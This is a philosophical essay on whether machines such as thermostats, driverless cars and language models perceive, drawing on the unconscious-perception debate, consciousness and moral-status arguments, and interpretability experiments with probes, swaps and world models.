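The requirement of integration implies that the camera system doesn't perceive, however accurate its list is. Burge might agree, but for a different reason, namely that there is no individual for the system's states to belong to. Others will think that presenting the scene as being a certain way, correctly or incorrectly, is enough for perception, and that the list does this. I don't think the example settles the matter, because our reaction to it depends on whether we already think of perceiving as something that an agent does.

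### Low on the scale or off it

If integration comes in degrees, a thermostat might have a little of it. Whether this is a problem depends on which of three things we are measuring: the number of contexts in which a system can use what it senses, how richly its sensory states are linked to its goals, memories and actions within a context, and how often it gets things right. A learner driver can use what she sees for almost any purpose, but she is unreliable at parking. The chimpanzee Sheba was reliable with numerals but lost the ability as soon as the sweets came back. A good thermostat is extremely reliable but scores very low on the other two measures.

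Suppose we give each of these a score from 0 to 1. The thermostat gets 0 for contexts, 0 for links and 0.99 for reliability. A jumping spider gets 0.2, 0.4 and 0.75. These scores are invented, but they show that the ranking depends on how we combine them. If we average them, the thermostat gets 0.33 and the spider 0.45. If reliability counts for three quarters of the total and the others for an eighth each, the thermostat scores higher, with 0.74 to the spider's 0.64. If we multiply them, the thermostat gets 0 and the spider 0.06.

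Multiplying the scores seems fairer than averaging them, because reliability shouldn't make up for a lack of everything else. The thermostat then gets a total score of zero, which puts it off the scale rather than low on it. But this is only because we gave it 0 for contexts and links, when we could have given it 0.01 for its one room and its one dial. We need a separate reason to give it zero, because the claim that perception comes in degrees doesn't establish where the scale starts.

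Experiments suggest that rats are sensitive to whether their actions work, since they press a lever less when pressing it no longer brings food. Suppose an electrician disconnects a thermostat from the boiler and wires it to an air conditioner. When the room gets cold, the thermostat's strip bends and starts the air conditioner, which makes the room colder. The thermostat will keep doing this indefinitely. It isn't even slightly sensitive to whether its action works, because the results have no effect on how it responds to cold.

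The test gives a mixed result for driverless cars. A car may choose another street when its usual one is closed, because its planner compares the results of different routes. But if someone reversed the steering so that turning the wheel left sent the car right, many cars would have no way to learn the new rule in time, whereas people can get used to distorting goggles. Even rats fail the test in some of their behavior, since they keep approaching food when this makes it disappear. We shouldn't conclude that they can't see where the food arrives. For perception, it should be enough that an animal can use what it senses in some actions that do respond to their results.

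With a few lines of code, an engineer could build a thermostat that meets the integration criterion. It would measure the temperature ten minutes after sending a current and reverse its rule if the room had become colder. Few people would say that this thermostat perceives the cold when the old one didn't, so anyone who uses the criterion has to appeal to how few goals its sensor serves, which is a matter of degree.

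## Whether perception must be conscious

An engineer can give a thermostat more goals and a rule for correcting itself, but few people would expect these additions to make it feel the cold. Perhaps it doesn't perceive the cold because it doesn't feel it. The philosopher G. E. Moore thought that perceiving is a way of being conscious. Phillips (2018) points out in *Unconscious Perception Reconsidered* that if Moore is right, unconscious perception makes no more sense than a red thing without a colour. Most researchers now reject Moore's view, largely because of experiments in which people use visual information about things they say they can't see.

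### Three kinds of evidence

Blindsight is the ability of some people with damage to the primary visual cortex to respond to things in a part of their view where they report seeing nothing. Stanbury describes DB, who lost this area on the right side of his brain during surgery for a tumour and then reported no awareness of anything on his left. Experimenters showed him a striped circle there and pressed him to guess whether the stripes were horizontal or vertical. He was right 90 to 95% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. The task measured only whether he could tell two orientations apart, not whether he could use the stripes for anything else.

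A woman known as DF lost much of her conscious vision to carbon monoxide poisoning. She sees blurred colours but can't tell a triangle from a square. She did no better than chance when Goodale and Milner asked her to report the angle of a slot, but when they asked her to post a card through it, she turned the card to the correct angle. Goodale and Milner explain the difference by two pathways in the brain, a ventral stream that supports visual awareness and a dorsal stream that guides movement. Scans showed damage mainly to DF's ventral stream.

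Continuous flash suppression can hide a picture from people with healthy brains. One eye sees a flashing pattern of coloured patches that changes about ten times a second, and the other sees a still picture. People usually report only the flashing pattern, often for many seconds. In 2006, Jiang and colleagues used this method to hide a nude photograph on one side of the view and a scrambled version on the other. They then briefly showed a striped patch and asked which way it tilted. People judge tilt more accurately where they are attending, so their accuracy indicated whether the nude had attracted or repelled their attention. Nude women tended to attract heterosexual men's attention, and nude men usually repelled it. The researchers excluded anyone who had noticed a difference between the two sides.

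### Unconscious or only unreported?

In *Debate on Unconscious Perception* (2016), Ian Phillips and Ned Block disagree about what such experiments show. Block thinks they give substantial evidence of unconscious perception, and his favourite example is flash suppression. Phillips doubts that the states in question are both unconscious and perceptual.

Phillips's doubt about consciousness begins with how experimenters ask their questions. DB had to choose between two orientations, but he decided for himself how much evidence he needed before saying that he saw something. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of such decisions, explains how far the two kinds of answer can diverge.

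Suppose a faint light flashes in one of two intervals. The signal in the viewer's visual system averages 0 without the flash and 2 with it, and varies around each average in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. If the viewer always picks the interval with the stronger signal, the probability of being right is

Φ(2 / √2) ≈ 0.92

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a value from a standard bell curve is below *x*. Now suppose the experimenter shows one interval at a time and asks, "Did you see a flash?" A viewer who says yes whenever the signal exceeds 1 will report 84% of the flashes, along with some that didn't happen. A viewer who says yes only when it exceeds 4 will report about 2% of them. These viewers are equally sensitive to the light, but one is much more cautious.

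Phillips calls this the problem of the criterion. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that the results of another blindsight patient, GY, fit a model in which he retains some sensitivity but sets a very cautious threshold for reporting. Some patients also report awareness when experimenters word their instructions differently. However, we can't tell from the model whether GY was conscious of the signals below his threshold. He often denied even feeling that something was there, and he once accused the experimenters of running a test without any cues. That is a surprising complaint from someone who was merely being cautious, although he may have had an experience too faint or strange to recognise as seeing.

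Michel and Lau reply to Phillips that the threshold may itself be part of perception, in which case performance below it really is unconscious. Phillips argues in *Better methods won't achieve consensus in consciousness science* that more careful measurement can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about how sensitivity and thresholds relate to consciousness.

### The person or the visual system?

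Experimenters can avoid the problem of the criterion by hiding a stimulus so well that people can't detect it better than chance, even when forced to choose. Norman, Akins and Kentridge did this in 2014 by showing a coloured disc and then a ring that hid it. They changed the lighting between the two, so that the ring could match either the disc's surface colour or the wavelength of the light the disc had reflected. People named the ring's colour about 25 milliseconds faster when the surface colours matched. Their visual systems had apparently achieved colour constancy for a disc they couldn't detect.

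This meets Burge's demand for constancy, but Burge also requires that a perception belong to the whole individual. Phillips argues that the disc may only have prepared the visual system to process a similar colour. If so, the person could not have used any information about the disc.

He finds support in a pointing experiment by Cressman and colleagues. People reached towards a square and had to change direction if they saw an arrow. Most of the visible arrows (80%) pointed the same way, and people learned to respond faster to those. A hidden arrow shown just before the visible one also sped up responses in its own direction. People's expectations changed how they responded to the arrows they saw, but not how the hidden arrows affected their movements.

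Block thinks the experiment with nudes is different because the pictures' effect on attention depended on each person's sexual preferences, and preferences belong to the person. Phillips replies that the effect of erotic pictures on people's pupils also depends on their preferences, and that this doesn't make pupil dilation something the person does. Block answers that pupils respond to attention and imagery as well as light, so they are a poor example of a mere reflex. He also denies that a state counts as the person's perception only if it is available to central agency, the system behind a person's deliberate actions. Phillips says only that without such availability we lack a positive reason to count it.

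The evidence from preferences is fairly thin. Block admits he knows of no other experiment in which preferences show so strongly in unconscious perception. Another set of studies found that odd pictures, such as one of a basketball game played with a watermelon, emerge from flash suppression sooner than ordinary ones. Phillips objected that such pictures may simply be easier to notice consciously. Block conceded that the usual controls were inadequate, but he still gives weight to the watermelon study because its designers matched the pictures for simple visual features.

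DF is a harder case for Phillips. She posts the card on purpose, and she couldn't do it without getting the angle right. Her grip also adjusts to the sizes of objects, which suggests some size constancy. Phillips suggests that DF chooses to post the card but that her dorsal stream works out the movement, much as an automatic pilot flies a plane. This is plausible in one respect, since she can't answer questions about the angle. But a skilled tennis player can't describe all the information that guides her racket either, and we still attribute the stroke to her.

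Phillips concludes that defenders of unconscious perception face a dilemma. If someone can distinguish a stimulus from others, they may be conscious of it. If they can't, there is little reason to say *they* perceive it. He suggests that whatever makes a perceptual state belong to a person may also be enough to make it conscious.

This dilemma would make a convincing example very hard to find even if unconscious perception were common, because the best evidence that a person perceives something is also a reason to suspect that they are conscious of it. The lack of a convincing example is therefore only weak evidence that unconscious perception doesn't occur. But Phillips is right that the experiments leave the matter open.

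### A boundary with no exact location

Taylor (2019), in *Fuzziness in the Mind*, thinks both sides are wrong to expect every state to either be a perception or not be one. He borrows an account of natural kinds popular among philosophers of biology. On this account, members of a kind tend to share a cluster of properties because similar mechanisms produce them, but a particular member may lack some. For perception, Taylor's cluster includes coming from the senses, involving constancy, belonging to the individual and being available to attention, though he leaves room for other properties.

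Blindsight has some of these and not others. GY distinguished targets faster when a cue drew his attention to the right place, and another patient, TN, avoided the obstacles in a hallway as he walked down it. But DB matched colours by wavelength, which suggests that he lacked colour constancy, and blindsight patients can't use what they register as freely as people with ordinary vision can. Taylor concludes that it is indeterminate whether they perceive. He means that there may be no fact for better experiments to discover, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

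Taylor's conclusion depends on his account of kinds, as he acknowledges, and it covers only the types of case he considers. All of them lack some of the properties or mechanisms of ordinary vision. We can't infer from them what to say about a system that had the whole cluster but was never conscious, and a machine might be such a system. On Taylor's account, we would also have to ask whether the machine's states arose from mechanisms that work enough like an animal's, because having the same properties by coincidence would not be enough.

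### What this means for machines

If perception can be unconscious, a driverless car could perceive a cyclist without feeling anything. If perception must be conscious, we need to know whether the car is conscious before we can say that it perceives her, and researchers have no agreed theory for determining that.

The human experiments support the first possibility only indirectly. DB, DF and the people in Jiang's experiment are all conscious, even if some of their visual states aren't. Perhaps an unconscious state can count as a person's perception only because that person is conscious of other things. The experiments can't rule this out, because none involves a subject who has never been conscious.

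Jumping spiders might provide a better test. Burge argues that we know they perceive but don't know whether they are conscious, which suggests that consciousness isn't part of what perception is. Phillips replies that the young chemist Lavoisier knew rain was water before he knew it was H₂O, even though water is H₂O. Block argues that the leading theories of consciousness don't apply to spiders, which is some reason to think they aren't conscious. But Phillips quotes the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who thinks we should remain agnostic about bees, so the spiders don't settle the question either.

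If Phillips's suggestion about people were true of every system, a car that met all of Burge's conditions would be conscious just because it perceived the road. Anyone who can't believe that must deny either that a car could meet the conditions or that meeting them guarantees consciousness in anything other than the animals we know.

Phillips also describes a way to accept what psychologists say about unconscious states while keeping Moore's view. A single atom of gold isn't golden, since it has no colour or shine. Following the philosopher Mark Johnston, we could say that the chemical element *makes up* the familiar metal only when there is enough of it in the right form. Similarly, the states that psychologists study might make up perceiving only when they are conscious. A car could then have states of the same scientific kind as ours without perceiving in the ordinary sense. Engineers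 could still study and improve those states under another name.

Requiring consciousness for perception might not exclude even the thermostat. In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), David Chalmers considered whether a thermostat has experience. He observed that experience presumably becomes simpler as we move from people to fish and slugs, and saw no obvious point at which it must disappear. He didn't claim to prove that thermostats are conscious, but he took the idea seriously. Someone who accepted it could no longer cite a lack of consciousness to explain why a thermostat doesn't perceive.

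### Using perception as evidence of consciousness

Some researchers treat perceptual abilities as evidence that a machine is conscious. In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues (2023) derived 14 indicators from scientific theories of consciousness. These include forming organised, integrated perceptual representations, telling reliable perceptual representations from noise, and modelling how the system's outputs affect its inputs. They assumed, as a working hypothesis, that performing the right computations is enough for consciousness. They concluded that no AI system of the time was a strong candidate for consciousness, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators.

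The indicators are only as reliable as the theories behind them, and many of those theories rely on experiments that compare seen with unseen stimuli. Phillips calls conditions such as blindsight and flash suppression "the beating heart of consciousness science". If researchers disagree about which of these states are conscious, they will also disagree about which theories the experiments support.

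Theories of consciousness are deeply divided between those that locate it in sensory processing and those that require information to be available for reasoning and action. On the first kind of theory, the camera system might be conscious of what it lists, depending on how it processes the images. On the second, it isn't, because nothing reads the list.

Demin, Webb and colleagues (2025), in *Engineering Sentience*, propose a definition of sentience that engineers could implement. They think sentience must involve more than encoding perceptual content, and they require a machine's sensory signals to be both assertoric and qualitative. An assertoric signal still presents the world as being a certain way even when the system also has the correct information, just as the lines in the Müller-Lyer figure still look unequal to people who know they are equal. Qualitative signals must reflect the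 system's own state, be immediately available to its central processing, and have definite similarities to one another. For example, the system's state for red might be closer to its state for pink than to the one for blue.

A language model can say that red is more like pink than like blue, but Demin and colleagues don't count this if the model is only repeating how colours look to people. They suggest building one network to process images and a second to estimate how likely the first is to be right. A central system would receive these estimates along with the images' contents. It could then treat the contents as doubtful without discarding them.

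Demin and colleagues give a useful account of how a machine could distinguish appearance from reality, but it is less useful for deciding whether the machine feels anything, because they assume that sentience consists in performing certain functions. Someone who rejects that assumption could accept that engineers had built everything they describe and still deny that the result was conscious.

*Just aware enough* (Meertens, Lee and Deroy, 2026) recommends evaluating awareness instead of consciousness, and defines awareness as the ability to process, store and use information in goal-directed action. By this definition, a robot could be aware of a box without experiencing it. Psychologists often use the word differently, and say that DB lacked "awareness" of the stripes because he reported no experience of them.

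They propose measuring awareness along several dimensions, including space, time and the system's own body, and testing each ability in varied conditions. More awareness isn't always better. In an experiment with a swarm of warehouse robots, Lee and colleagues varied how precisely the robots knew where boxes were and how much they knew about their own faults. The robots weren't most efficient when they had the most information of both kinds.

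Such a profile could record that a driverless car locates cyclists well but rarely detects dirt on its camera. However, it wouldn't show that the car perceives in Burge's sense, because Meertens and colleagues don't require a unified subject that has the information. They can evaluate a whole swarm without deciding whether the swarm, each robot or neither perceives.

### Perception and moral status

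A being has moral status if it matters for its own sake, so that harming it could wrong *it* and not only its owner. Many philosophers think this depends on being able to feel, especially to have good and bad experiences. On this view, a car that perceived cyclists would not necessarily have moral status. If perception can be unconscious, the car might feel nothing. Even if perception must be conscious, the car could see a cyclist without finding the experience pleasant or unpleasant. Some philosophers hold that any conscious experience is enough for moral status. On their view, if perception must be conscious, a car that perceived cyclists would have moral status.

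A being might also feel without perceiving. On Burge's view of pain, a machine could in principle be in pain without representing anything about its surroundings. Demin and colleagues' definition doesn't settle whether a machine can suffer, because a signal can be assertoric and qualitative without being unpleasant.

Other philosophers base moral status on agency, such as having desires that others could frustrate or being able to act for reasons. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues, 2024) considers agency as a possible basis alongside consciousness. Perception matters more on these views, because an agent usually needs to find out about the world to get what it wants. But the party-planning agent in Smallville may have desires without perceiving anything, while the camera system with the unread list may perceive but has no goals that anyone could frustrate.

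Better perception would not strengthen a driverless car's claim to moral status. A camera that detected cyclists from twice as far away would make the car safer, but it would not make arriving matter any more to the car.

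## Whether an internal state guides the output

An engineer can confirm that nothing reads the camera system's list of people and cars by searching the program's code. This doesn't work for a trained network, where one layer may hold thousands of unlabeled numbers for every word or patch of a picture. A researcher might find a pattern in these numbers that varies with the position of a cup and still not know whether the pattern affects what the network does.

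Integration and most accounts of function depend on an internal state's effect on the output. Experimenters therefore have to distinguish the information that a network uses from the information that an observer can decode from it.

### A probe that succeeds and an erasure that does nothing

An internal state can carry information that has no effect on the output. In an invented example, a network uses photographs of apples on a conveyor belt to reject the bruised ones. A researcher trains a probe, a small classifier that takes the numbers in one layer as its input, to tell whether the warehouse lights were bright or dim. The probe is right for 98% of 1,000 new photographs, half of them taken in each light. She then finds the direction along which the layer's numbers differ between bright and dim photographs, and sets every photograph to the average position along it. A new probe trained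 on the altered numbers does no better than chance, but the network still rejects exactly the same apples.

Suppose the layer holds just two numbers, *a* for bruising and *b* for brightness, and the next layer computes

rejection score = 4*a* + 0*b*

Information about the photograph's brightness reached this layer because earlier layers passed it on with everything else, and training never removed it because it did no harm. In the terms of *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), the layer has high mutual information with the brightness, but none of its states plays a role that depends on what the state is about.

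### Harding's three conditions

The philosopher Jacqueline Harding turns this distinction into tests in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), which takes three conditions that many philosophers accept and works out how to check them in a language model. A pattern of activity should carry information about a property, the system should use that information to perform its task, and a particular state should be able to misrepresent the property. Harding offers these conditions as building blocks for a theory, not as a definition. They apply to parts of a system, so a state could meet all three without our attributing anything to the machine as a whole.

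Her test for information is a successful probe. If *Z* is the property and *h* the network's state, the information that the state carries about the property is

*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

where *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the state and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss can't be lower than the uncertainty that remains, so subtracting the loss from *H*(*Z*) gives a minimum for the information. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit. A probe that always gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 has a loss of −log₂ 0.9, or about 0.15 bits, which means that the state carries at least 0.85 bits about whether the subject is singular.

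To test for use, the experimenter reduces this information, leaves the rest of the state as it was, and checks whether the output gets worse *in an expected way*. In an example Harding takes from a referee, a model assigns probabilities to the verb after "the man with the children", with 99% for "is" and 1% for "are". If the intervention changes this to 50% each, the model has lost the information it needed to choose between singular and plural. If it changes to 99% "was" and 1% "were", the output may be worse, but the singular is still far more likely, so the experimenter has damaged something else.

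A researcher can test for misrepresentation by changing the state she suspects is wrong. Suppose a model wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and she suspects that one of its states represents "waltzes" as a verb. She can shift that state towards the value it has for nouns. If she is right, the model should become more confident that the sentence is grammatical. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) applies the same three conditions to a small circuit that compares inputs, for example to check whether two faces have the same expression. An altered circuit treats two different inputs as the same and so produces the wrong label. The paper suggests that misrepresentation helps explain this mistake.

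*Representation in large language models* (2025) raises two objections to Harding's conditions. The first is that they make representation relative to a task, so a state might represent a word's part of speech when the model judges grammar but not when it translates, and such narrow attributions explain less. The second is to the misrepresentation condition, which the paper drops because it holds that representing and misrepresenting don't explain anything on their own. The first objection is fair, but researchers can meet it by repeating an experiment with many tasks. Dropping the misrepresentation condition may suit a general theory of representation in language models, but it would weaken a theory of perception if perceptions must be able to be wrong.

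### States that work like beliefs

Researchers have also looked for internal states that mark a sentence as true or false. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes looking inside the model because the usual ways of measuring belief, such as offering someone bets, don't work on a language model, which can't collect winnings. Herrmann and Levinstein disagree with critics who say there is nothing to find because the model only predicts the next word. They think this confuses what a system's training rewards with how the system achieves it. Evolution rewarded people for having descendants, and keeping track of the truth helped them do that.

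They set four standards, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- Accuracy: the state should usually be right about settled questions that the model has had a chance to learn about.
- Coherence: it should extend to combinations of sentences with "and" and "not", and stay the same when someone rephrases a sentence.
- Uniformity: the same method of decoding should work for the locations of cities and for the sizes of numbers.
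- Use: the state should guide what the model writes.

Earlier work by Herrmann and Levinstein illustrates why a probe's accuracy is not enough to show that it detects what a model takes to be true. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes that seemed to do this. Their test sentences included "Paris is the capital of France" but no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. Coherence isn't enough either, because a probe could be tracking whether most Westerners believe a sentence, which also behaves fairly consistently across sentences.

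A thermostat fails the standard of coherence because no state of its bimetallic strip stands for a compound such as "it is cold and it is not dark". A jumping spider's visual states may well fail it too. Coherence is a standard for belief, and someone who agrees with Burge that perceptions lack the structure of sentences shouldn't expect a perception to meet it. Of the standards for belief, the standard of use is the one that also applies to perception.

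### From probes to swaps

Probes take little compute to train, but a flexible probe may learn to compute a property itself instead of reading it from the network. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks to detect this. They gave each word a random label, so that "cat" might always be type 7 and "run" type 3, and trained the same kind of probe to produce the labels. The network can't contain labels assigned at random afterwards, so a probe that does well must have memorised them. Suppose one probe scores 97% on parts of speech and 92% on random labels, and a simpler probe scores 95% and 70%. The simpler probe would be better evidence about the network, because much less of its score could come from memorisation.

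Even a probe that passes this check shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, researchers change the network's internal activity and see whether the output changes as predicted, a method called causal intervention.

Ablation, the simplest intervention, removes a state or part of one, often by setting it to zero. But zero may not mean "no information". If a number in the network normally lies between 8 and 12, setting it to 0 gives the later layers an input that never occurred in training, and that alone may ruin the output. Researchers can use the average value instead, and compare the damage with that from ablating a random part of the same size. Harding adds that probe results for other properties should be the same before and after the ablation. A lack of damage is also hard to interpret, because the network might have a second copy of the information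 elsewhere.

Swapping is usually more informative. The researcher runs the network on one input, *x*, but sets a state to the value it has under another input, *x′*. The effect on an output *y* is

P(*y* | *x*, with *h* set to *h*(*x′*)) − P(*y* | *x*)

We can say the network uses the state if this difference is large and matches what the state's supposed content predicts. For example, *x* might be "The man with the children" and *x′* "The men with the children". If the swap raises the probability of "are" from 0.01 to 0.90, the effect is +0.89, in the predicted direction. An equally large rise in the probability of "banana" would show only that the swap had disrupted the network.

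The swapped value comes from a real input, which makes it more natural than zero. However, researchers often swap only the part of a state that lies along one direction, and this can produce a convincing but false result, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda pointed out in 2023. Imagine a state with two numbers. The first is 1 for singular subjects and −1 for plural ones, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for every ordinary sentence, though it would make the verb plural if it were ever negative. A singular sentence has the state (1, 0) and a plural one (−1, 0). If a researcher swaps only the part along the diagonal between the two numbers, the singular sentence's state changes like this:

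(1, 0) → (0, −1)

The verb becomes plural, as she predicted. But the intervention worked by giving the second number a value it never normally has, and the number that carried the information still has no effect. Swapping the whole state is a useful check, because it would have given (−1, 0) and left the verb unchanged.

Steering doesn't need a second input. The researcher adds a multiple of some vector *v* to the state:

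new *h* = *h* + *αv*

*Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of such methods, says they commonly assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in one layer and that the direction is the same in every context. Steering may fail where these assumptions are false. Where it succeeds, it shows only that a direction can influence the output. A strong push along a direction may make a model write about storms even if the model does not use that direction when it reads about a storm.

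### A board the network never saw

The best-known early experiment used Othello, a game in which two players place discs on a 64-square board and turn over the discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to predict legal next moves from the sequence of earlier moves. The network received only the names of the squares, never the board itself.

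Li and colleagues found that a nonlinear probe could read the arrangement of the discs from the network's internal activity. They then changed this activity until the probe gave a different board, and compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the new board. Seven Mental, a set of online reading notes, gives the probes' error rate as 1.7 to 4.8%. It also reports that the intervention reduced the average number of wrong predictions from 2.68 to 0.12 and worked even for boards unlike those in training. The network was therefore using something that carried information about the board.

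A year later, in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a much simpler description of how the network represents the board. They labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, as Li and colleagues had done. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted numbers, could then read the board, and according to the same notes it was right about 99% of the time. They could also change the network's moves by adding and subtracting vectors.

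Let *t* be +1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let *m* be +1 for a disc belonging to the player to move and −1 for the opponent's. A disc's colour is then *t* × *m*, with +1 for black. If the network stores *m*, a linear probe for colour is right on Black's turns and wrong on White's. A more flexible probe can do the multiplication itself, which makes it look as if the network stored the board in a complicated form. A probe can therefore fail because the researcher looked for the wrong property.

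Choosing how complicated a probe may be is an example of a general problem that also arises for causal abstractions. A causal abstraction is a claim that a network carries out a certain algorithm. It needs a map from the network's states to the algorithm's variables, so that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same result as changing the matching state in the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network can be matched with any algorithm under reasonable assumptions. Roughly, a layer whose state differs for every input contains enough information to work out anything about the input, and a sufficiently complicated map can also pick out whichever state makes the later layers give the required answer.

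Similarly, McGregor and colleagues showed that every system behaves rationally on some account of its beliefs and goals. One response is to allow only simple maps, and most researchers use linear ones. Sutter and colleagues point out that without that restriction, there is no principled way to balance a map's simplicity against its accuracy. The Othello experiments are persuasive partly because the linear description is so simple. An enormous probe with the same accuracy would be much weaker evidence.

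### How a language model finds the end of a line

Othello networks learn one artificial game, but in October 2025 researchers at Anthropic described something similar in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, and compared it with perception. Many documents have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts such a text must predict where each line breaks. A person can see when a line is running out of room, but the model receives only a series of numbers that stand for tokens, which don't show how many characters each token contains.

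In one prompt from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), lines hold at most 50 characters and the last one reads "element with atomic number 13, also called". That is 42 characters, so 8 remain. The next word, "aluminum", takes up 10 with its space and full stop, so the model should start a new line. If the text describes element 50 instead, the next word is "tin", which fits.

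Gurnee and colleagues rewrapped ordinary prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and looked for a state that varied with the number of characters since the last line break. After an early layer, a linear probe predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect. The average states for the 150 possible counts lie on a curve that twists through about six dimensions, not on the straight line that the probe's success suggests. The researchers say they made no progress when they began with probes and swaps alone, because they were looking for quantities that the model doesn't cleanly represent.

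They then tested whether the model used the curve. Ablating these dimensions greatly increased the model's errors when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise. Harding's phrase "in an expected way" requires a selective effect like this, which a general malfunction wouldn't produce. In a second test, they replaced the state for 42 characters with the average state for other counts. Changing only the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

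The researchers also traced how the model compares the count with the width of earlier lines. Attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between tokens, rotate one curve so it lines up with the other when the end of the line is near. Several heads do this at different distances from the end. One head gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left, but the other heads' outputs distinguish the two cases.

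Gurnee and colleagues used their knowledge of the mechanism to construct an illusion. In files that record changes to computer code, the symbols "@@" can mark where a count should start. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminum prompt without changing the length of the line, some of the counting heads attended to it as well as to the previous line break, and the model no longer predicted a new line. Of the 180 pairs of characters they tried, most reduced the probability of a line break only moderately, while a few, mostly from code, reduced it a great deal. The model errs by applying a normally useful rule in the wrong setting, as the child on the glass platform does. Harding's test suggests also restoring the correct count to see whether the line break returns.

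The comparison with perception has some merit. The model's state tracks the length of a line even when two lines of the same length have no tokens in common, so it has something like a constancy. But it is doubtful that the length of a line is distal, because the line is part of the text that the tokens encode, so any perception here would be perception of text. Gurnee and colleagues say they are not claiming a direct analogy with human illusions.

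Other models may not depend on the curve in the same way. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that a helix fitted one model's states fairly well for counts from 20 to 150, with an R² of 0.69. Ablating the helix in one layer had little effect on line breaking within that range, but did more harm as the lines became wider. Either the model had another way to track the familiar counts, or the helix was partly a pattern that an observer could use but the model did not.

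### One state, many uses

The character count guides one decision, but integration requires a state to be available for many decisions. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and other researchers at Anthropic looked for such states in later Claude models. According to global workspace theory, the brain's specialised processes work largely in isolation, but some of their results enter a shared workspace that many other processes can read.

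The Jacobian lens gives every token in the model's vocabulary a direction in each layer. It finds the direction for "spider" by calculating how small changes in the layer would affect the model's tendency to write "spider", now or later, and averaging the result over a thousand texts. The averaging is meant to remove effects specific to one text. At any moment, only about 25 of these directions are noticeably active, and together they account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity.

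One prompt reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model answers 8, and "spider" shows up in its middle layers although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers swapped the activity along the directions for "spider" and "ant", the answer became 6. Across 50 questions that needed an unstated step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answers. If the animal swap had worked only because the direction for "ant" contained a little of the answer "6", both swaps would have taken effect at the same depth.

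The researchers next compared what a probe detects with what the model uses. For 90 questions, they built a probe for the unstated step without using the Jacobian lens, then split the probe into a part that the lens directions could express and a remainder. The first part accounted for only about 10 to 15% of the probe's variance.

| What the researchers swapped | How often the answer changed as predicted |
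|---|---|
| The part that the lens directions express | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with activity along the relevant lens directions held fixed | 6% |

Most of what let an observer identify the unstated step therefore did little to produce the answer. This resembles the apples example, but it is less extreme and occurs in a working model.

To test for integration more directly, the researchers made the same swap in prompts that asked for different things. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the capital, language and continent that the model gave. They tried 16 such operations on countries, months, animals and number words. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. Those success rates are modest, and the stronger swap is more likely to put the network in an unnatural state. Swaps worked much more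 often for countries than for number words, and failures were most common where the original concept was only weakly present along its direction.

When a model was given a passage in Spanish, the word "Spanish" was about equally readable from its internal activity in every task, but the effect of swapping it for "French" depended on the task. After the swap, the model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed when a French sentence interrupted the text. The pattern held across eight passages. The model therefore used this state in some tasks but not in others, where it must have used other states that carried the same information. Whether a particular state guides the output has to be determined separately for each task.

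The researchers also returned to line breaking. When the model simply continued a text, no numbers appeared along the lens directions, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties did not move the line break. When they asked how long the line was, numbers did appear, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked for the first letter of the count, the swap changed the answer from F to S. This recalls DF, who could post a card through a slot whose angle she could not report. Unlike DF, the model could report the count as soon as someone asked for it.

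Some of these findings follow partly from the method. The lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model writes, so they would be expected to affect its reports. The unstated steps and the differences between tasks are better evidence, because nothing in the method guarantees them. Outsiders also can't inspect Claude's internal activity as Anthropic can. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model, and Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces responses from experts the company invited. Two of them, Dehaene and Naccache, are among the neuroscientists who developed the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they explain that the report was still changing while they wrote, partly in answer to their questions.

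The paper takes no position on whether Claude has experiences. It supports a claim about access, with two qualifications. The researchers found no clearly separate modules competing for entry, and the sharing happens as activity passes from layer to layer, without the feedback loops that the theory describes in the brain.

### Would a thermostat pass?

A thermostat easily meets Harding's three conditions. The bend in its strip carries information about the temperature. To test for use, we can press the strip into its warm-room shape. The current stops, as we would expect if that shape has the content *warm*. To test for misrepresentation, we can hold McCarthy's candle under the strip in a cold room until the heating goes off, then bend the strip back to its cold-room shape. The heating comes on again, so the correction improves the thermostat's performance.

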